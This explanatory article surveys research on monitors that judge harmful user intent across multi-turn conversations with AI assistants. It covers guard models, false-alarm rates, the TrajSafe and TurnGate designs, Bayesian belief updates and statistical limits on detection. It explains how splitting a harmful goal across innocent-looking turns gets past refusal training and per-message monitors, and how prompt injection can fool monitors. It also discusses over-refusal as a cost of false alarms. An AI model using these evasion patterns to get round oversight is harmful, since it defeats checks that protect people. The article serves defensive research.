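# Training monitors to detect harmful intent in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants

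## Why intent is judged over a whole conversation

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a language model that answers a person's messages one at a time, taking the earlier conversation into account. A user message and the assistant's reply make up a turn. Developers train assistants to decline requests that would help someone do harm, but this training is brittle, so deployers typically add a second layer of defence (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*). This layer is a monitor, a separate model or procedure that reads the conversation and decides whether to intervene. The assistant being monitored is called the target assistant. Monitors have particular difficulty with users who pursue a harmful goal through a series of innocent-looking messages, because every message may pass when checked on its own.

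A guard model is a ready-made classifier that can serve as a monitor or as part of one. It takes a written policy and a piece of conversation, and labels the user's message or the assistant's reply safe or unsafe. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model released by Meta that uses six numbered categories of unwanted content, including criminal planning and illegal weapons. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if the text is unsafe, lists the violated categories on the second.

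A monitor can raise a false alarm over a benign conversation or miss a harmful one. False alarms can easily cause over-refusal, which is the refusal of a harmless request. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "How to kill a Python process?", where a programmer wants to stop a program but a model reacts to the word "kill" and refuses to help.

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator chooses the threshold at which the score sets off an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. Because misuse is rare, even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports on a system at Anthropic in which Claude assesses the safety of the whole conversation after each of its replies. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the system caught 78% of the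 conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged. The stronger classifier also makes mistakes, so the true share of misses is uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that these rates hold and one conversation in a thousand is harmful. Out of a million conversations, the system would catch 780 harmful ones, miss 220, and raise almost 10,000 false alarms, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. This is why Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by their catch rate at a fixed limit on false alarms, and avoid summary scores that shift with the proportion of harmful cases in the test set.

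### Intent, message and conversation

The user's intent, the harmfulness of a single message, and the harm that the whole conversation makes possible are easy to confuse.

A message is only evidence of its sender's intent. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), the document that sets out how Claude should behave, gives the example of 1,000 people sending the same question about which household chemicals make a dangerous gas when mixed. Most are curious or want to stay safe, and a few may mean harm. Claude cannot verify any sender's intent, so its answer works as a policy towards all of them. Helping is the sensible policy for most such questions, but some tasks could do so much damage that Anthropic wants Claude to decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer.

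Users sometimes reveal their purpose. Someone who asks how to whittle a knife should get an answer, unless they say they want to use it to kill their sister. Anthropic adds that Claude may stay wary for the rest of that conversation, even if the user claims to have been joking. A later question about sharpening wood tools would look ordinary to a monitor given only that question.

Unlike intent, the harmfulness of a message depends on its words and what they ask for. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show that wording alone can change whether an assistant answers. They gave OpenAI's model o3 two requests for the same technical information about setting off a material common in fireworks. The model fully answered the request worded like an engineering exercise but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspect. Neither request stated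 what the user meant to do with the information.

In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate intent from topic and wording more systematically. They wrote 115 sets of requests, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, and kept the subject, level of detail and difficulty as constant as they could. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Meta's much smaller Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers about equally often on average, but GPT-5.4 was more often safe on all three versions of the same task. An average over unrelated prompts hides that difference, so it can't show whether a model responds to intent or only to alarming vocabulary.

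The harm that a conversation makes possible can exceed anything visible in its parts. A user may ask a string of narrow technical questions, each with an acceptable answer, and end up with a procedure that the assistant would have refused to write out. Or the user may collect harmless facts about a person until they suffice to find that person. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, turn this into a definition. Let *g* be a risk score between 0 and 1 that uses the current turn alone, with an alarm threshold τ, and let *G* be a score that also uses the preceding turns, with threshold θ. Risk has accumulated over the conversation when three conditions hold:

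- the conversation as a whole violates the policy;
- the highest value of *g* over all turns stays below τ;
- the highest value of *G* reaches θ.

The definition depends on the scorer, so a scorer that judged single turns more accurately would shrink the class. The definition also excludes conversations in which even the full history shows no sign of harmful intent, and no monitor that works from the text can catch those. The same pattern occurs in images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies picture stories whose hateful meaning comes from the sequence of images, and recommends that providers keep the user's inputs in order and evaluate their accumulated meaning before generating each new picture.

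Suppose a user asks three questions about a phone: what a parental-control app can show, whether the phone displays a notice while the app is running, and whether another device can manage the settings. A parent preparing a first phone for a nine-year-old might ask all three, and so might someone who hopes to read a partner's messages in secret. The questions and answers are the same for both users, and each is harmless by itself. A further remark, such as that the partner must not find out, might distinguish the two users. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) simulates a closely related case, in which a parent asks about the same capability over five turns but moves back and forth between ordinary parental-control questions and requests to watch a sixteen-year-old's phone covertly.

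Because intent is so hard to read, one alternative is to judge only the assistant's output, and Yuan and colleagues argue for something close to this. Their training method multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, so an unsafe answer scores zero however useful it is. In a controlled comparison, it made answers to ambiguous requests safer than refusal training did. The argument is strong for a single exchange but weaker for a series of answers, because each answer can stay within the policy while their combined content does not. Keeping answers general doesn't guarantee safety either. Uppaal and colleagues found that high-level replies to ambiguous requests were often still unsafe because they revealed mechanisms or weak points, even though they listed no steps. Intent also still matters under OpenAI's policy, since the assistant should refuse even otherwise allowed information when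 a user plainly states a wish to do harm.

### The same goal in one message and in several

Guo, Xu and Ritter measured how much difference it makes to spread a harmful objective over several messages. They tested three assistants on 132 malicious goals from a benchmark they built for the study out of older collections of harmful requests. In one condition, a single message contained the whole objective. In the other, a second language model played the user and worked towards the same objective step by step, adapting each message to the assistant's previous replies.

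The harm score is the share of the 132 conversations in which the assistant produced a harmful completion for the malicious goal. WildGuard, the guard model of Rao and colleagues, was the judge.

| Target assistant | Whole goal in one message | Same goal over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.85% (13 conversations) | 86.36% (114) |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.76% (1) | 42.42% (56) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.00% (0) | 14.39% (19) |

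The last row shows that GPT-5-mini would have scored perfectly on a test with single messages, but it helped with about one goal in seven when the simulated user worked toward the goal in stages. This is probably because the assistant's refusal training responds to a goal stated in a single message, and a user who spreads the goal over several turns doesn't have to state it in any one of them.

A longer conversation holds more replies and so more chances for a harmful one, but this could explain only part of the rise. If each of five replies carried the same independent 9.85% risk that Llama-3.1-8B showed on single messages, about 40% of its conversations would contain a harmful reply, compared with 86% in the experiment. For Qwen3-4B, the same calculation gives under 4%, compared with 42% in the experiment.

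The judge, WildGuard, is a more serious reason for caution because Rao and colleagues trained it on separate prompts and on pairs of one prompt and one response, not on long conversations. Their human annotators also agreed only moderately about which responses were harmful, with a kappa of 0.50 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The decimals in the table therefore deserve little weight, though noise in the judge is very unlikely to explain the difference between 13 and 114 conversations. Guo, Xu and Ritter also kept or rewrote only goals that naturally fall into at least three stages of work. They simulated the users and acknowledge that the simulator cannot capture the variety of human adversaries. Real people may be cleverer than the simulator, or less patient. The percentages describe three modest models from 2024 and 2025 under these conditions and do not estimate how often misuse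 succeeds in practice.

*SafeMT* (2025) independently supports the direction of this effect. It tested models that handle both images and text in dialogues of up to eight turns, and found that harmful responses generally became more frequent as the dialogues grew longer. For some models, going from a single prompt to two turns already made a marked difference.

### From guard models to monitors with memory

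Llama Guard, an early guard model from 2023, could take one turn or many as input, but its training data consisted of single exchanges. Inan and colleagues took a collection of human conversations with an assistant, kept only the first user message of each, and generated new replies. This gave them 13,997 labelled prompts and responses for training and evaluation. The public test sets they used, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set, were not designed to test for harm that develops over a conversation. The WildGuard dataset of 2024 was much larger but similar in form, and Pramod and colleagues note that papers on guard models still report accuracy over single prompts and responses.

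*Defensive M2S* (2026) lists the multi-turn benchmarks CoSafe (2024), which studies attacks that refer back to earlier messages, and SafeDialBench (2025), which has 4,053 dialogues. Not all such benchmarks test a monitor well. In the CoSafe conversations that Mishra and colleagues examined, every positive example had three user messages and every negative example had one, so a program could have separated them perfectly by counting messages.

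Work on monitors that explicitly follow a conversation accelerated in 2025 and 2026. *DeepContext* (2026) criticises earlier defences for assuming that the current turn is enough to judge whether it is safe, and instead carries a memory from turn to turn. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) extends the idea to cyberattacks split across separate conversations. Its monitor caught 85.0% of these attacks with false alarms in 4.30% of benign conversations, whereas a standard monitor had a false alarm rate of 9.01% when catching as many. In *TurnGate*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked when the dialogue as a whole becomes sufficient for harm, rather than whether a given turn is unsafe. Llama Guard flagged only 0.2% of the harmful conversations in their tests, and the same share of the benign ones.

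Some guard models can follow a conversation. Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to small versions of Llama Guard 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and measured how often a harmful conversation received a higher score than a benign one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, and perfect ordering gives 1. Both models came close to 1 on synthetic conversations, but on attacks written by people, Llama Guard 3 fell to 0.695 while Qwen3Guard stayed at 0.997. These results do not strictly contradict those of Shen and colleagues, who tested a larger Llama Guard on other conversations and scored actual alarms rather than the ordering. But they suggest that access to the history is not enough by itself to ensure accurate detection. Much also depends on which conversations the model was trained on and where the operator sets the threshold.

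### Two ways of training a model

Supervised fine-tuning is one of two training methods common in this field. Developers show an existing language model inputs paired with the outputs they want, such as a conversation paired with the word "unsafe", and adjust the model's internal parameters to make those outputs more probable. The method works well when someone can write down the right answer for each example.

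In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs and a reward function scores them. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. This suits decisions whose merit appears only later, such as whether to interrupt at the second turn or wait for the fourth. Developers often fine-tune a model first, to teach it the form of its task, and then use reinforcement learning to improve its choices. Guo, Xu and Ritter did this for the monitor they trained alongside their benchmark.

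## How the user, the assistant and the monitor are modelled

To learn when to step in, a monitor needs practice conversations in which its actions change what happens next. Guo and colleagues generate these conversations with three language models, which play the user, the target assistant and the monitor, called TrajSafe. Before each conversation, the training program draws a goal from a collection of goals labelled benign or malicious. The simulated user receives the goal, but only the training program has access to the label.

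Each turn then consists of three moves:

- the user reasons in private and sends a message: (cₜ, qₜ) ~ User( · | goal, hₜ₋₁)
- the monitor reads the dialogue and writes feedback for the assistant: mₜ ~ Monitor( · | q₁, m₁, r₁, …, qₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, qₜ)
- the assistant answers: rₜ ~ Assistant( · | hₜ₋₁, qₜ, mₜ)

At turn t, cₜ is the user's private reasoning, qₜ is the user's message, mₜ is the monitor's feedback and rₜ is the assistant's reply. The history hₜ₋₁ contains all messages and replies before turn t. The sign ~ marks a random draw, because a language model can respond to the same input in different ways. The terms after the bar are the party's state, which is all the information available to it at that moment.

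The user's state contains the goal and the dialogue. The monitor's state contains the dialogue, its own earlier feedback and the new message, but not the goal or the reasoning behind the message. The assistant receives the dialogue, the new message and the monitor's advice, but not the user's goal.

Guo and colleagues print one conversation in detail, in which a parent wants to watch a sixteen-year-old son's phone. The parent first asks for a quick way to install a monitoring app and hide it from the son. The monitor gives feedback telling the assistant not to help install or hide the app and to suggest open parental controls instead. The assistant refuses accordingly. In the second turn, the parent asks about approved parental-control apps, the monitor gives no feedback, and the assistant answers normally.

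The monitor's state includes its own past feedback because a conversation can continue after the monitor has intervened. The same polite question can mean something different after two refusals than at the start of a conversation.

### The label in the reward

After a training conversation ends, the reward function can use the label to reward the monitor for staying silent if the user's goal was benign, or for intervening a few times if it was malicious. This is harmless because the reward is used only in training, and a deployed monitor receives only text. If the monitor's input included the label, the monitor would most easily learn to copy it and ignore the conversation. It would then score perfectly in training but be useless in deployment, where there is no label. Because the label is used only in the reward, the monitor can do well only by learning which features of the dialogue correlate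 with the label.

When a benign and a malicious conversation look alike, training favours the response with the highest average reward across both, rather than the best response to each. Which response that is depends on how common each kind of conversation is. Guo and colleagues use 250 malicious and 250 benign scenarios for reinforcement learning, so an ambiguous conversation is as likely to be malicious as benign during training, which is very different from real traffic.

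The pseudocode for the training procedure, Algorithm 1, does not fit this account. It starts the record of each conversation with the goal, then generates the monitor's feedback from that record and the new message. Taken literally, this shows the monitor the goal, which the equations leave out. This is probably loose notation, since the pseudocode gives the same record to all three parties and a literal reading would also show the assistant the goal. Guo and colleagues also state that the guard models in their comparison had the same conversation context as TrajSafe. The discrepancy matters because a monitor that had the goal in both training and testing would get results it could not repeat with real users. It can be settled only by checking the training code.

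### A monitor that reads the reply first

Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, put their monitor, TurnGate, at a later point in the turn. The user sends a message and the assistant writes a candidate response, which the user has not yet received. The monitor then reads

xₜ = (q₁, r₁, …, qₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁, qₜ, candidate response)

and chooses between two actions. Pass delivers the candidate response, and the conversation moves on to the next turn. Block withholds it, puts a refusal in its place and ends the conversation.

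A block ends the conversation, so the monitor must have passed every earlier reply, and xₜ does not need to include the monitor's past actions. This simplification leaves out whatever a user does after a block. Shen and colleagues call the set-up a proof of concept and expect that it would extend to conversations that continue after a block.

A monitor's options depend on whether it acts before or after the assistant replies. TrajSafe is response-blind, meaning that it has read all the earlier replies but decides before the next one exists. It can therefore shape that reply, for instance by instructing the assistant to stay general. TurnGate is response-aware. It reads the finished reply, which might be harmful, and can only let it through or stop it. If the assistant has answered a worrying question in harmless generalities, TurnGate can pass the answer, while a response-blind monitor has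 to predict how the assistant will respond.

TrajSafe's training depends on what the user wants, while TurnGate's depends on whether delivering the assistant's response would complete what a harmful goal requires (a later section defines this point, the closure turn). The correct TurnGate decision can therefore differ between two users who send identical messages if the assistant has told one of them more.

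### View, cadence and score

TrajSafe and TurnGate are two of many possible designs. Pramod and colleagues describe monitors in general by a view, a cadence and a scoring function. The view is the part of the conversation the monitor reads, and the cadence is the set of messages at which it judges. The scoring function turns the view into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their experiments. The monitor raises its alarm at the first message in its cadence whose score reaches a threshold.

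Their description covers agents, which are assistants that use tools such as email or web search, so a conversation can include messages from tools. The first three monitors in the table below come from their experiments.

| Monitor | View | Cadence | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-message | the assistant's current message | every assistant message | the assistant's action |
| Sequential | all messages so far | every message | the intent of all the tasks together |
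| Sequential, action version | all messages so far | every assistant message | the assistant's current action |
| TrajSafe | dialogue, own feedback, new user message | every turn, before the reply exists | what advice the assistant needs, if any |
| TurnGate | dialogue, new user message, candidate response | every turn, before delivery | whether to deliver the reply |

TrajSafe fits the scheme only loosely, because it produces advice rather than a number. Among the others, a monitor whose cadence leaves out the assistant's messages can never raise an alarm on one of them, even if it is plainly harmful. A wider view also requires more reading. Over ten messages of equal length, the single-message monitor reads at most ten messages, while one that rereads everything at each message reads 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55.

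The scoring function can matter as much as the view. Pramod and colleagues also tested their monitors on prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants a harmful instruction in material that the agent will read, such as an email. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitor, the sequential version scored 0.52 at ranking harmful cases above benign ones, where 0.5 is chance, while the action version scored 0.985. On harmful goals that a user had split into steps, the two scored 0.96 and 0.95. The gap on injection seems to arise because the planted instruction appears in both the harmful and the benign cases, which differ only in whether the agent obeys it. Judging the purpose of the text cannot separate them. The two monitors also differ in how often they score, so the difference in what they judge may not fully explain the gap. Still, modelling the user's intent is of little use when the danger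 doesn't come from the user.

### Intent as a hidden state

Engineers treated a user's wishes as a hidden quantity long before there were chat assistants. The speech recognisers in early telephone and in-car systems got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, so the systems could not determine with certainty what the caller wanted. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reviews the approach that grew out of this problem. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models a situation whose true state the machine cannot observe directly. The state may change at each step, depending only on the previous state and the machine's last action. The machine receives observations that depend on the state and keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It chooses its actions using the whole belief rather than a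 single best guess.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Observations for Dialogue Management* (Williams, Poupart and Young) uses a pizza order to illustrate the benefit of a POMDP. A caller asks for a small pepperoni pizza, and the speech recogniser gets this right with confidence 0.83. When asked about the crust, the caller says "just normal", but the recogniser outputs "large normal" with confidence 0.35. A conventional program must either keep "small" or overwrite it with "large". The POMDP shifts a little of its belief towards "large" and waits for more evidence.

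Young and colleagues split the hidden state into the caller's goal, what the caller last said and the history of the dialogue. A monitor of typed chat has an easier task in one respect, since it receives the words exactly as the user wrote them. Only the goal behind them is uncertain. The POMDP's rule for updating the belief then reduces to this:

new belief in a goal ∝ P(this message | this goal, dialogue so far) × belief in the goal just before the message

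The sign ∝ means that the results still need scaling to add up to 1. If the goal can change between turns, the last term must first be adjusted to allow for that.

In another respect, the monitor's task is much harder, because the user may be hiding their goal. A caller who orders a pizza wants the machine to understand, and repeating the order raises the probability the machine assigns to it. A user with a harmful goal benefits from choosing messages that honest users also send, which keeps the probability of each message similar for the two kinds of user.

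Recent security work uses the POMDP directly. *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (2026) applies it to assistants that search through documents before answering. The hidden state includes whether the intent is benign or malicious, and the monitor can approve, mitigate or refuse. Because the state also covers documents, tools and attack strategies, the monitor can't compute an exact belief, so it keeps a structured summary in ordinary language instead. In *Robust Critics* (2026), the assistant itself infers what the other party wants. A language model proposes several hypotheses, a second model scores them, and the system picks one at random, with higher-scoring hypotheses more likely to be picked.

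TrajSafe and TurnGate don't explicitly compute such a belief. They map text directly to an action, and anything they have learned about intent is stored in their parameters. Bayes' rule therefore doesn't describe how they work, but it is still a standard for judging them.

### Three messages through Bayes' rule

With only two labels and a fixed goal, the belief is a single number, the probability that the goal is malicious. After each new message, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a malicious goal by a likelihood ratio, the probability that a malicious user would send that message at that point in the conversation divided by the probability that a benign user would. A ratio of 5 means that malicious users would send the message five times as often as benign users would.

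As a made-up example, suppose one conversation in 1,000 is malicious and three messages have ratios of 5, 8 and 10.

| Stage | Likelihood ratio | Odds, malicious to benign | Probability of malicious intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | – | 1 : 999 | 0.1% |
| After turn 1 | 5 | 5 : 999 | 0.5% |
| After turn 2 | 8 | 40 : 999 | 3.8% |
| After turn 3 | 10 | 400 : 999 | 28.6% |

A malicious user is 400 times as likely as a benign one to send these three messages, but the probability that the user is benign is still about 71%. Whether the remaining 29% is enough to justify stepping in depends on the possible harm. It would be plenty for a weapon that could kill thousands, but rather little for a prank.

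The result depends heavily on the starting point, or prior. In a training set with equal numbers of malicious and benign conversations, the same three messages would give odds of 400 to 1 that the conversation is malicious, a probability of 99.8%. A monitor trained on such a set can learn to weigh the evidence in messages well and still flag far too many benign conversations in use, unless the operator adjusts the threshold to real traffic.

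The table has no row for the assistant's replies. If the assistant knows nothing about the user's goal beyond the dialogue, it is equally likely to write a given reply to either kind of user, so the reply has a ratio of 1 and a perfect reasoner would learn nothing about the user's intent from a candidate response. Real monitors are imperfect, and a strong assistant may have understood the dialogue better than a small monitor, in which case its refusal is a useful hint. Replies also give context for the next message and affect how much harm the conversation makes possible, which is why TurnGate reads the latest one.

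Multiplying the ratios is always correct if each one takes the earlier dialogue into account. Scoring each message by itself and multiplying the results also requires the messages to be independent once the label is known, which they rarely are. Someone who has asked what a parental-control app can show is likely to ask next whether the phone displays a notice, whatever their purpose. Suppose that, once the earlier messages are taken into account, the second and third messages have ratios of only 2 and 3 instead of 8 and 10. The combined ratio then falls from 400 to 30, and the probability from 29% to about 3%.

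Treating dependent messages as independent can also understate the evidence of harm. Three messages may each be equally common among both kinds of user, and so have a ratio of 1 when scored alone, even though hardly any benign user would send all three. Multiplying the separate scores gives 1 × 1 × 1, and the belief doesn't change. A user creates this situation by splitting up a harmful goal, so a monitor that assumed independence would miss the cases it is meant to detect. Pramod and colleagues describe a message that gives almost no sign of harm alone but makes harm nearly certain when read with the earlier messages.

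The classic dialogue systems made a similar assumption. Williams and colleagues assumed that a caller's next words depend only on the caller's current goal and the machine's last action. This is reasonable for someone booking a flight, but it fails for someone who is working through a plan and chooses each question based on earlier answers. Guo and colleagues do not need this simplification because their simulated user's state includes the whole dialogue.

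The same scheme applies to users' explanations. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) studies benign users whose opening request looks malicious. One asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then explains that it is for a marketing course. After such clarifications, the models tested met between 37.0% and 75.2% of the points on a checklist of what the user legitimately needed. Part of this caution may be sensible, since a malicious user can type the same sentence. If 90% of honest users and 60% of malicious users would offer a harmless explanation, the likelihood ratio is 0.67, so the odds that the user is malicious fall by only a third. An explanation should lower those odds further if it would be hard to invent.

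### If the goal changes

In the training conversations of Guo and colleagues and of Shen and colleagues, the user's goal is set before the first message and does not change. This is a common simplification. Young and colleagues report that one well-known type of dialogue system normally treats the caller's goal as constant, and *IntentRL* (2026), which trains an agent to ask clarifying questions before a research task, defines the user's intent as fixed throughout the dialogue. Williams and colleagues instead use a model in which the goal usually stays the same but can change, for example when a caller learns that there are no direct flights and settles for a connection.

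A monitor that makes the simplifying assumption that a user's goal is fixed can give far too much weight to a long, innocent beginning. Suppose the prior is again 1 in 1,000, and a user sends ten ordinary messages, each of which a malicious user is half as likely as a benign one to send. The user then sends a message that a malicious user is 1,000 times as likely to send. If the goal is fixed, the ten ordinary messages lower the odds of malice by a factor of 1,024, and the alarming one only brings them back to about 1 in 1,000. If a benign user instead has a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning malicious before each later message, the ordinary messages can't push the probability of malice towards zero, and it is about 67% after the alarming message.

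Users change their minds, and language models track these changes poorly. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into dialogues in which the user revises or withdraws requirements. Across 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the dialogues contained more outdated information. On a separate test, keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average score from 0.367 to 0.467. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) uses a POMDP in which the hidden intent changes at every turn. Both works study ordinary tasks, and neither tests a monitor. But a monitor is also a language model reading a long dialogue, so it could similarly keep attributing to the user a purpose they have dropped.

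It is often impossible to tell from the text whether the user's goal changed. Mishra and colleagues use the term "intent drift" for a session that moves gradually away from its declared or initial purpose, and their system tracks how far the meaning of the conversation has moved from its starting point. Drift can come from an honest user who wanders from topic to topic or from a user who had a harmful goal all along and opened with small talk. The difference may not matter much for deciding on the next reply, since both histories can lead to the same request, but it affects how much weight the early turns deserve.

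The conversation with the parent is ambiguous evidence of whether TrajSafe tracks intent. The monitor steps in only at turns 1 and 3, where the parent asks for covert surveillance. Guo and colleagues interpret this as a sign that it tracks intent rather than keywords. But a monitor that read one message at a time could have done the same, because both requests reveal their purpose openly. A monitor that inferred a single fixed malicious goal might have been expected to step in at turn 2 too, where the parent asks about open parental controls. Helping at that turn is still sensible, because the help is harmless whatever the parent intends.

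### What the two labels stand for

Two labels, benign and malicious, are enough for the user's hidden goal. Like Uppaal and colleagues, Yuan and colleagues add a category between them. They call it dual-use, for requests that seem legitimate but could be harmful depending on how much practical detail the answer contains. This category describes the request rather than the person. Yuan and colleagues assign it from the prompt alone, and they acknowledge that such judgements are rather subjective and that their classifier tends to label dual-use prompts as malicious. In a model with a hidden goal, a dual-use request leaves the monitor's belief that the user is malicious somewhere between 0 and 1.

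A more serious difficulty is that papers and datasets define "malicious" differently. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets mark a conversation as positive if the user tried to get forbidden content, and others only if the assistant supplied it. If a user asked for help with a break-in for five turns and was refused each time, Guo and colleagues would label the goal malicious. TrajSafe would receive no reward for interventions during training if it had made none. For Shen and colleagues, the conversation never enables harm, so there is no right moment to block it. Pramod and colleagues would count an alarm as false if the assistant refused from the outset, because it never acted on the request. Mixing such datasets would train a monitor on contradictory labels for the same text.

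Both people and AI agents can cause harm without malice. *Moderation by Interrogation* (2026), a study of AI agents that conceal their aims on a social network, lists as a limitation that dividing agents into malicious and benign misses those that cause harm by accident while following benign instructions. Similarly, a hobbyist who wants to build something dangerous out of curiosity has no wish to hurt anyone, but the assistant's answer could do as much damage as if an attacker had received it. If a user's goal can only be labelled malicious or benign, the developer has to choose one of those labels for the hobbyist, and the monitor learns that choice.

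Both labels are also attached to simulated users who adapt their questions to the replies but keep pursuing the same goal. A real person may lose interest after a refusal, or reconsider when the assistant asks what the information is for. Shen and colleagues leave longer conversations with several intentions to future work. Training can reward a monitor for preventing a harmful answer, but it can't reward one for changing the user's mind until simulators include users who can be talked out of a plan.

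## What the monitor sees and what it cannot tell apart

If benign and malicious users are equally likely to send a message, that message is no evidence of the sender's intent. If this is true of everything the monitor can read, a larger model, a better training method or more data will not help it tell the two kinds of user apart.

Real users with harmful intent rarely write exactly what benign users write. A monitor can use small differences in their messages to tell them apart, but there is an exact statistical limit on how well any monitor can do this.

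### The lowest possible error

Let P(x) be the probability that a conversation with a benign user produces the transcript x, and Q(x) the probability that a conversation with a malicious user does. The total variation distance between the two is

TV = ½ × the sum over all transcripts of |P(x) − Q(x)|

The distance is 0 if both kinds of user produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if no transcript ever comes from both. Suppose that only three transcripts are possible:

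| Transcript | Benign users | Malicious users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The distance is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2) = 0.2. If half of all users are malicious, the best a monitor can do is flag C but not A. Flagging B doesn't change the average error, so we assume the monitor doesn't flag it. The monitor then misses 70% of the malicious users and falsely flags 10% of the benign ones, an average error of 40%, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

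In general, the best monitor assigns each transcript to the kind of user who produces it more often, and it is wrong whenever the other kind produced it. The lowest possible average error is therefore (1 − TV)/2, which is again 40% here.

Average error is a poor guide when misuse is rare. If one user in 1,000 were malicious, the rule with the fewest errors would be never to raise an alarm, which would be wrong only 0.1% of the time. A second form of the limit is that the catch rate minus the false alarm rate can never exceed TV, however common misuse is. An alarm on C alone catches 30% of malicious users at a false alarm rate of 10%, and an alarm on both B and C catches 60% at 40%, so the gap is 20 points either way. An operator who tolerates false alarms in only 1% of benign conversations could raise the alarm on a random tenth of the C transcripts, but would catch just 3% of malicious users.

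The limit depends on how much the monitor sees, because a narrower view makes some transcripts look the same. If a monitor cannot distinguish A from B, the distance is still 0.2, because benign users produce "A or B" with probability 0.9 and malicious users with probability 0.7. If it cannot distinguish A from C, the distance drops to 0, because both kinds of user produce "A or C" with probability 0.7. Merging transcripts can never increase the distance, because differences in the same direction add up to the same total as before and differences in opposite directions cancel out. The same is true of summarising the conversation before the monitor reads it, since different transcripts can end up with the same summary.

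The best possible monitor with a wide view is at least as good as the best possible monitor with a narrow one. This guarantee does not cover real language models, which may overlook the important passage in a long text or answer a poorly chosen question about it.

Nobody knows P and Q for real users, but test results give a lower bound on the distance between them within a dataset. If a monitor catches 70% of harmful conversations and raises false alarms in 10% of benign ones, the distance is at least 0.6 in that dataset, given what the monitor sees. Some of that distance may be an artefact of the dataset, as with the CoSafe conversations that a program could sort by counting messages.

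### How long a goal can stay hidden

Researchers in automated planning study a related problem, in which an observer watches an agent move towards a goal. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) introduced a measure called worst case distinctiveness, the largest number of steps an agent can take along an optimal path before its goal becomes clear. *Generalising Planning Environment Redesign* (2024) defines it for two goals as the length of the longest opening sequence that the plans for both goals share. The parent and the jealous partner who ask the same three questions about a phone share at least three steps.

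"Design" refers to the purpose of the measure, which is to find changes to the environment that make goals show earlier. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2019) use an airport as an example. Its worst case distinctiveness is 4, and a redesign reduces it to 0. But it is 6 if agents may stray two steps from an optimal plan. Chat users don't have to take the shortest path and can add small talk or ordinary questions for as long as they like, so without a limit on detours, worst case distinctiveness has no upper bound. The nearest equivalent to a redesign in chat might be an assistant that asks what a task is for before going into detail, so that honest and malicious users have to behave differently sooner.

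Worst-case distinctiveness ignores how often people take each path. In the example with three transcripts, either kind of user can produce all three, so the user's goal never becomes certain, yet C is three times as common among malicious users. Worst-case distinctiveness is therefore better suited to a determined user who deliberately keeps to paths that benign users also take, while total variation distance is better suited to the mix of users a monitor sees in practice.

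Later work covers observers who see only part of what an agent does. *Goal Recognition Design with Non-Observable Actions* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) counts the steps an agent can take before the observed part of its path reveals its goal, and reduces that number by choosing where to place sensors. *Privacy Preserving Plans in Partially Observable Environments* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2016) considers how an agent can keep its goal private by following paths that could lead to several goals. *Accounting for Observer's Partial Observability in Stochastic Goal Recognition Design* (Wayllace, Keren and colleagues) adds actions with uncertain outcomes and calculates the expected maximum number of steps before the agent reveals its goal. Giving a conversation monitor access to the assistant's replies or tool results is like adding a sensor.

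### What each view leaves out

Each way of restricting the view makes particular pairs of conversations look alike:

| View | What the monitor cannot tell apart |
|---|---|
| Latest user message | the same question asked after a threat and after small talk |
| All user messages | the same questions answered in generalities and in usable detail |
| Full history, without the new reply | a next reply that is harmless and one that is harmful |
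| Full history and candidate response | users with different purposes who have the same conversation |
| History of an agent, without tool results | an email sent for the user and one sent because a web page contained an instruction to send it |

A monitor that reads an entire conversation still has no access to what the same person wrote in other sessions. None of the monitors compared below read the assistant's internal activations either, which might contain evidence that doesn't appear in the text.

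### The case for reading the reply

Shen and colleagues argue that a monitor that reads only the user's messages must either block too much or let harmful replies through. The same questions may be safe if the assistant answers in general terms and harmful if it supplies the missing details, and the user's messages don't show which it will do.

Suppose ten conversations contain the same user messages, and the assistant is about to give general advice in five of them and usable details in the other five. A monitor that doesn't see the replies receives the same input ten times, so the total variation distance between the two groups of inputs, which sets the limit on error, is 0. The monitor can block all ten replies, five of them needlessly, or allow all ten, including five harmful ones.

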